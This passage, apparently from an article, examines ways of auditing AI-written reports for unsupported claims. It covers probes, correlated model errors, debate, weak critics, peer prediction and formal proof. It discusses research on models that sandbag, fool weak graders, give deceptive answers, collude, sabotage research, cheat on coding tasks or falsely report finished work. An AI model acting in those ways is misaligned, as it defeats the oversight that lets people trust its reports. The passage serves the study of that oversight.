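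A probe did detect sycophantic lies when its training data included them alongside the other kinds of statement, so the information was still there and the failure was in the choice of training examples. Training as a chat assistant seems to have made the problem worse. Transfer from factual statements to sycophantic lies was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe used to audit reports written for a client who hopes for a certain result should therefore be trained on sycophantic lies as well.

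Negation can cause similar trouble. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in some early layers classified simple statements almost perfectly but got nearly all of them wrong when a "not" was added. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Scientific reports contain many negative findings, so an auditor should test a probe on those before trusting it. Servedio et al. (2025) raise the broader concern that many of the encouraging results come from artificial datasets and may not carry over to text that models write themselves.

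### What a probe's verdict means

A probe can succeed without detecting what the model knows. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that, across 14 models, controlling for the confidence of the model's output removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal. Most of what the probes detected was therefore available from the outputs alone. An auditor should check whether a probe provides information beyond the model's output probabilities, especially for claim C, which a model might assert with complete confidence.

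*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported text from the hidden states of a model that reads the text but didn't write it. This helps auditors, who can't see inside many commercial models, but it also means that a strong signal doesn't prove the model that wrote the text knew its claim was unsupported. The probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on a different question-answering dataset, but their default thresholds were even further off there than on the original data. Auditors would need some clean labels to set the thresholds.

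A probe can fail even when the model knows that a claim is unsupported. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that fail because of their training context, while another probe can still recover the truth from the same activations. If a probe finds nothing wrong with claim C, the model may wrongly treat the claim as supported, or the auditors may have trained the probe on the wrong examples.

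### Why a copy of the audited model is a doubtful judge

A copy of the audited model shares its mistakes as well as its knowledge, so the copy should be most useful as a strong student when the audited model would have recognized that its claim was unsupported if asked. If the audited model knowingly makes unsupported claims, whatever led it to do so may also lead the copy to approve them.

A different model is not fully independent, because models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from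 the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies.

This distorts their verdicts on each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same provider, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A weak grader supervising a stronger model may likewise label sound claims as unsupported when they are too difficult for it to assess.

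*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how alike two models' mistakes are with a score that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the models' probabilities.

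Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models tend to resemble good judges anyway, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

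Switching to another kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a specialised judging model called Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, literal reading or unwritten conventions.

### What a different grader can add

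A grader that makes different mistakes can help even when the strong model shares the error. In the weak-to-strong experiments from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, students got some questions right that only the grader had known. The researchers used this to recalculate how much a student could gain. Accuracy is averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks:

| Model | Accuracy compared with the untrained student |
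|---|---|
| Weak grader | +4.1 points |
| Student trained on weak labels | +7.4 points |
| Usual ceiling, from training on clean labels | +11.2 points |
| Ceiling if the student also learned everything the grader knew | +14.1 points |

The student closed 46% of the gap between the grader and the usual ceiling, but only 33% of the gap between the grader and the higher ceiling. On new questions, it tended to give the answers it would have given before training. A student that learns from a few labels to reject particular faulty comparisons might similarly go back to accepting them in new reports.

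### When a model holds back

A strong model that knows a claim is unsupported might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when judging it. Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on tasks that included graduate-level science, then tried to restore their abilities with supervision from a weaker model.

A model regained most of its performance when the researchers first trained it to imitate the weak supervisor's demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to give answers that fooled the grader.

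This is likely because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does. A model that is holding back rarely gives a good answer, so most of the reward goes to answers that only look good to a weak grader. Imitating even mediocre demonstrations may get the model to make a real attempt, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

This suggests starting an audit with ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, and being suspicious of any student that learned only from the grader's approval. The evidence is indirect because the models performed tasks rather than judging claims. Underperformance that researchers trained into a model may also be easier to remove than underperformance that arose on its own.

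The result also depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. A model that could tell them apart might do its best during training and hold back again afterwards, and the change would not show up in its training results. This is less of a worry with a very small grader, but the model that has to stop holding back is the strong student, whose size makes the problem much harder to rule out.

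## How can one find the unsupported claims that the audit misses?

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 claims and 200 of them are unsupported. The weak grader can recognise 150 of these. The other 50 are in its blind spot, like claim C (the faulty comparison of p-values). The strong student flags 90% of the unsupported claims that the grader can recognise, none of those in the blind spot, and 5% of the supported claims.

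| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, and the grader can recognise it | 135 | 15 |
| Unsupported, in the blind spot | 0 | 50 |
| Supported | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 625 | 9,375 |

Recall is 135/200, or 67.5%, and precision is 135/625, or about 22%. The auditors can't see this table, though. After checking the 625 flagged claims, they know that 135 are unsupported, but they don't know whether the other 9,375 claims contain 5 more unsupported ones or 500.

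### Checking the claims nobody flagged

The most direct approach is to have experts check a random sample of the unflagged claims. With 65 misses among 9,375 claims, a sample of 300 contains about two on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 65/9,375)^300 ≈ 0.12.

So about one audit in eight would find no misses, and even then recall could be low. If 1% of the unflagged claims were unsupported, a sample of 300 would still contain no unsupported claims about 5% of the time. Auditors who find no misses therefore can't rule out about 94 misses in total at 95% confidence, which would mean a recall of 59%. Finding two misses isn't much more informative, since it is consistent with a total of about 8 to 220.

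These figures also assume that the experts notice every flaw in the sample. If they notice only half, the chance of finding nothing rises from 12% to 35%.

Sampling by type of claim helps. If 500 of the unflagged claims compare two groups, and all 50 blind-spot errors are among them, a random sample of 30 comparisons has about a 96% chance of containing at least one error. Auditors who don't know where the blind spot is could still draw separate samples of comparisons, causal claims, extrapolations and so on. But they have to choose the categories, and a flaw spread thinly across all of them will remain hard to find.

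### Why agreement is no help

Measuring how often the student agrees with the weak grader would take much less work, but it can't show whether the claims in the blind spot are supported. The student and the grader accept all 50 of these claims, so they agree every time, and they would also agree every time if all 50 were sound. The theory of clean labels includes a more general version of this point.

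A second audit can be just as misleading. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose a second student, trained on the same labels, finds 120 of the 150 unsupported claims that the grader can recognise, and 108 of these are among the 135 that the first student found. The ecologists' formula then estimates the total as 135 × 120/108 = 150. This is the correct number of errors that the grader can recognise, but it leaves out every error in the grader's blind spot. Two models from different families would be a better pair, although their errors are often correlated too.

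### Planted errors

Auditors can also plant known errors, as Litvak did to test AI reviewers. If they plant 100 errors of kinds that the grader can recognise, the student will flag about 90, and the auditors will estimate recall at 90% instead of 67.5%. To estimate recall correctly, they would have to draw 25 of the 100 errors from the blind spot, which they can't do deliberately unless they already know what it contains.

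The strongest published results of this kind come from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well AI checkers find errors in papers that evaluate public policies. They wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, then tested 80 combinations of models and settings. On papers with a single known error, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. The best models of February 2026 found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

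This is remarkable progress, but the 99% applies only to errors in the codebook, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that it covers every error. Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, and bad papers usually do. The checkers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to identify papers that needed no human review.

Planted errors would be more informative if the people who planted them had not helped build the grader. Auditors could also use errors that nobody planted, such as mistakes in published papers that became known after the models' training cutoff. Some of these are errors that the original authors and reviewers never thought of, but somebody eventually recognised all of them.

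### Debate as a way to improve the labels

To find the unsupported claims that the audit misses, auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on the grader understanding the flaw without help. Debate might provide it, because a stronger model finds the flaw and the grader only has to follow the explanation.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debate to improve the weak labels before training the student:

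1. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argued for opposite answers to a question, in three turns.
2. A 7-billion-parameter model read the question and the debate, and learned from clean labels to judge the answer.
3. The researchers trained four such graders on different debates about the same questions and averaged their verdicts.
4. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the averaged labels.

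The table shows accuracy in percent. PGR compares the student with the original grader, which saw no debates.

| Dataset | Original grader | Student, ordinary labels | Student, debate labels | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
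| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic HH (chat preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The improvements in PGR look large because the gaps were small, between 2 and 4 percentage points. Debate raised accuracy by only about one point or less. On the chat preferences, even the ceiling accuracy was close to chance. A single grader given the debates was barely more useful than one without them, and most of the gain appeared only when the researchers averaged four graders that had the debates. Extending the debates beyond three turns didn't help.

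A later test, closer to an audit, was less encouraging. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 17 November 2026), a research note on work still in progress, describes attempts to distinguish real AI safety research from subtly sabotaged versions. Debate had little or no benefit over a single judge. The researchers then had many agents search in parallel, each for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised AUROC by about 0.09, but the difference was within the noise.

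The two experiments are compatible. Lang, Huang and Li trained their graders to use the debates, and their questions had short answers. In a sabotaged codebase, someone first has to find the flaw, and a debate between models that both miss it won't help the judge.

### When a weak judge can use an objection

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate works. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. Another copy of the model decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged the solution. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model defending its solution.

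Debate helped three of the five pairs of models, raising the average F1 for correct and incorrect solutions by 14 to 16 points. It had no clear effect on the other two pairs, which included the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters. Two conditions separated these groups:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them.

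One of the programming problems involved building a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposed program accepted a case with three nodes and a sum of 3. The judge checked the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a sum of at least 5, the judge only had to check a small calculation rather than find the flaw itself. It confirmed the objection and rejected the program.

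A critic could do something similar for claim C. A p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an effect 2.17 standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.20 corresponds to 1.28. If both effects point in the same direction and have equal standard errors, the difference between them is (2.17 − 1.28)/√2, or about 0.63 standard errors. That gives a p-value of about 0.53, so the trial provides hardly any evidence that the drug works better in women. A small grader might still check this calculation correctly even if it would never have produced it.

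Small judges may not do their own checking. The judge gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy, but in only 31% with a full debate and 16% with a single critique. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for an input of zero, but the judge rejected the objection after describing a special rule for zero that wasn't in the program. For the kind of grader an audit relies on, it may be safer to have a program perform the critic's calculation.

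The paper on these experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), also reports that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Auditors could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique of each claim. Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters learn from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when the judge was deliberately weakened during training, an extra rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to the level a normal judge achieved without it.

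Debate can also make verdicts worse. In experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as with either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible. This would be a serious problem when all copies of the strong model make the same mistake about a claim. As *Debate update* describes, some arguments may also be too large for any debater to reliably find their flaws.

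### Asking the weak model for criticism instead of a verdict

The weak model can also be the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. The comment could be as general as a suggestion to check for a missing condition.

With Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) as the strong model and a 3.8-billion-parameter version as the critic, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 50.5% to 52.0% for a single attempt. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 83.8% to 90.4%, but this second gain is useful only if someone can tell which of the 16 answers is correct.

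On an instruction-following test, the corresponding share rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. It still reached 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, which suggests that most of the gain came from the chance to revise. On the science questions, however, such critiques eliminated the gain.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to behave as if they had received the critique:

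1. The strong model writes several answers to each question, and the weak model comments on each one.
2. The strong model revises its answers.
3. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique was relevant.
4. The strong model, without seeing the critique, learns to match the word probabilities that it would have produced with the critique in view.
5. The process starts again with the updated model.

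Qwen3-4B's score on 121 science questions that it hadn't trained on rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers suggest that scientific reasoning needs every step to be right, so a vague critique often isn't enough.

Criticism is promising for an audit because the critic doesn't have to understand claim C. A general request to check the statistics might be enough if the strong model can identify why the comparison is invalid but hadn't checked. If it shares the mistake, it will probably defend the comparison. Training on critiques is harder than using them because the filter that selects critiques needs the correct answer. Auditors would need clean labels for the training claims, or the filter would keep critiques that lead the model towards the weak grader's mistakes.

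### Splitting the search

Yudelson's agents each looked for one kind of problem, and an audit could divide its work the same way. One agent would look only for comparisons between groups that lack a test of the difference, another for numbers without a matching run, and another for conclusions that go beyond the sample. With only a general instruction to find unsupported claims, the model has to generate this list itself.

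For claim C, the narrow question is much easier than the general one. The agent has to find a comparison and check whether the report includes a test of the difference, which even a small model might manage. The method depends on the question writer already knowing about the flaw, so it has the same limit as planted errors. It can extend the audit to a flaw that experts know about and the grader doesn't, but it won't discover a new kind of flaw unless one of the agents has a broader task.

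More agents also produce more false alarms. If 20 agents each wrongly flag 1% of the supported claims, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 18% of those claims. In the worked audit, that would be nearly 1,800 false alarms instead of 490. The auditors would have to set stricter thresholds, which would lower the recall of each search.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers. It comes from research on rewarding people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models. The weak grader only estimates how likely one model's answer is, with and without seeing another model's answer, and doesn't judge whether an answer is right.

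For models s and t with answers A_s and A_t, the score of s is

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t),

averaged over all pairings. Suppose the grader gives t's answer a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.08 after reading s's answer. Model s earns log 4, or about 1.39. If its answer is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.01, it earns log 0.5, or about −0.69. An empty answer earns about zero.

The guarantee is that honesty is an equilibrium. If all the other models report honestly, no model can expect to gain by doing otherwise, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that all the models, including the grader, share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related. It covers a single model deviating, but not several colluding. It applies only to models that try to maximise the score or are trained on it.

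Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version for models with different priors, as long as these come from the same population. No model can then expect to gain more than ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and graders are each at least

(16(I + L)/ε) · log((I + L)/ε + k/δ),

where k is the number of possible answers, I limits how informative one answer can be about another, and L limits how far the models' priors differ. With two possible verdicts, I = L = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 240 participants and as many graders. The experiments used only a handful, so the case for peer prediction in practice rests mainly on their results.

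In one experiment, the grader had only 135 million parameters and no fine-tuning. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge was less effective.

A weak grader can work better than a strong one. A grader that can't solve the problem relies on the other answer for its prediction much more than one that can, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and gets a lower score. A 0.36-billion-parameter grader gave the honest version of Qwen2.5 7B a higher score than the deceptive version on 78.5% of questions.

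The scores are less useful for finding individual errors. With the 0.135-billion-parameter grader, they correlated at only about 0.10 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the correlation was −0.16. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. Scores averaged over a whole subject matched accuracy much better in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but for general knowledge the correlation was −0.56. An auditor could use such scores to choose which model to trust on biology, but probably not to choose which of 10,000 claims to check.

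Collusion is a practical problem too. When half or more of the participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter grader rewarded deception. Results with a smaller grader were mixed.

Honest mistakes matter more for the blind spot. If every participant mistakenly believes that claim C is supported, their answers predict each other very well. Peer prediction can reward a model for reporting what it believes, but it can't correct a belief that all the models share. It should help most when the audited model knows that its claim is unsupported and several other models would say so.

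### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can check an argument without understanding its subject. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program verifies that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The check works the same way whether a trusted person or a deceptive model wrote the proof.

A reader can easily miss a sign error, for example, but a proof checker rejects any step that depends on it, unless the formal definitions or the theorem contain the same error.

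The remaining risk is that the formal statement may not match the paper's text, which the checker doesn't read. For example, a paper might claim that every function with properties P and Q is bounded. If the formal definitions of P and Q contradict each other, no function has both properties, so the formal theorem is trivially true. The checker will then accept the proof even though the paper's claim may be false.

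Small conventions can have the same effect. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A Lean statement can therefore look identical to the one in the paper but mean something different. A proof can also rely on an extra axiom that assumes the hard part, so auditors should have Lean list the axioms the proof uses.

A person or a weak grader still has to compare the statement and its definitions with the text. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it requires understanding the subject, so a grader can have a blind spot here too.

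Most scientific claims have no formal version. Lean can't establish that a cited paper exists (claim A) or that 91% came from a particular experiment (claim B), although provenance checks similarly require a mechanical link to the evidence. Lean could check the arithmetic that shows claim C is unsupported, but someone first has to notice that the text asserts a difference between two groups and that this difference needs testing.

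### The case for expecting undetected errors

Proof checkers and simple calculations work because they have clear criteria. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine research that lacks such criteria. They ask what would happen if AI agents did most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They conclude that the agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone.

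The argument starts from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a larger one. Agents that learn such tasks from human approval will make the mistakes that people approve of. Later reviewers are likely to miss these mistakes because their judgement has the same flaws.

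The worked audit shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer trains the audited model to avoid flags, which removes 80% of the errors that the grader can recognise but none of those in the blind spot. That leaves 30 recognisable errors and 50 blind-spot errors in 10,000 claims. The student now catches 27 of these 80, so its recall has fallen from 67.5% to 34%. The auditors see only that confirmed errors have dropped from 135 to 27. The reports do contain fewer errors, but the audit now misses most of those that remain.

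Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to review than human research for other reasons too. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that people can't follow. They also produce a lot of material. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse the evidence, and was unsure how far to trust the analysis.

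Even correct findings can lead to a wrong conclusion if the auditors combine them badly. Suppose ten studies each provide evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Correlated errors between models would have the same effect when some agents from one model family write the studies and others review them.

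This also limits decomposition and debate. Splitting a hard judgement into parts helps if the parts are easier to judge, but some will still need judgement. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods do not account well for errors that the answers share.

### How strong is the argument?

Yudelson and colleagues cite the argument as a motivation for their experiments on sabotaged research. Their results so far don't settle whether it is right, since debate hardly helped and the gain from splitting the search could be noise. Sabotage is also a different problem, because someone planted the flaws on purpose. *Verifying the Verifiers* is more encouraging. An AI checker with 99% recall shows that AI can now find some errors that were hard for it to find in early 2025, at least once people have described them.

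The argument's main weakness is that it doesn't establish how common undetected errors will be. People judge hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks badly by definition, so the important question is how much of the research consists of such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point to current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or falsely report having finished their work. These examples show that models produce misleading results, but they are weak evidence about undetected errors because people caught them.

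The argument also applies less strongly to ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that physics recovered from mistakes such as the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, because experiments eventually contradicted them. They worry about alignment because a wrong safety assessment could lead to disaster before anyone can correct it. If claim C is wrong, a larger trial that directly compares women with men can show it. Such a trial takes years, and it tests whether the claim is true rather than whether the original evidence supported it, but it doesn't depend on the grader's understanding of statistics.

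Several proposed experiments would also help test an audit. In one, a team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Another uses questions that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else, so the specialists' answers can serve as clean labels. For a weak-to-strong audit, statisticians could label a large set of subgroup comparisons and withhold the labels from both the grader and the student. The auditors could then add debate, critiques or a divided search one at a time and measure how many of the faulty comparisons each method finds.
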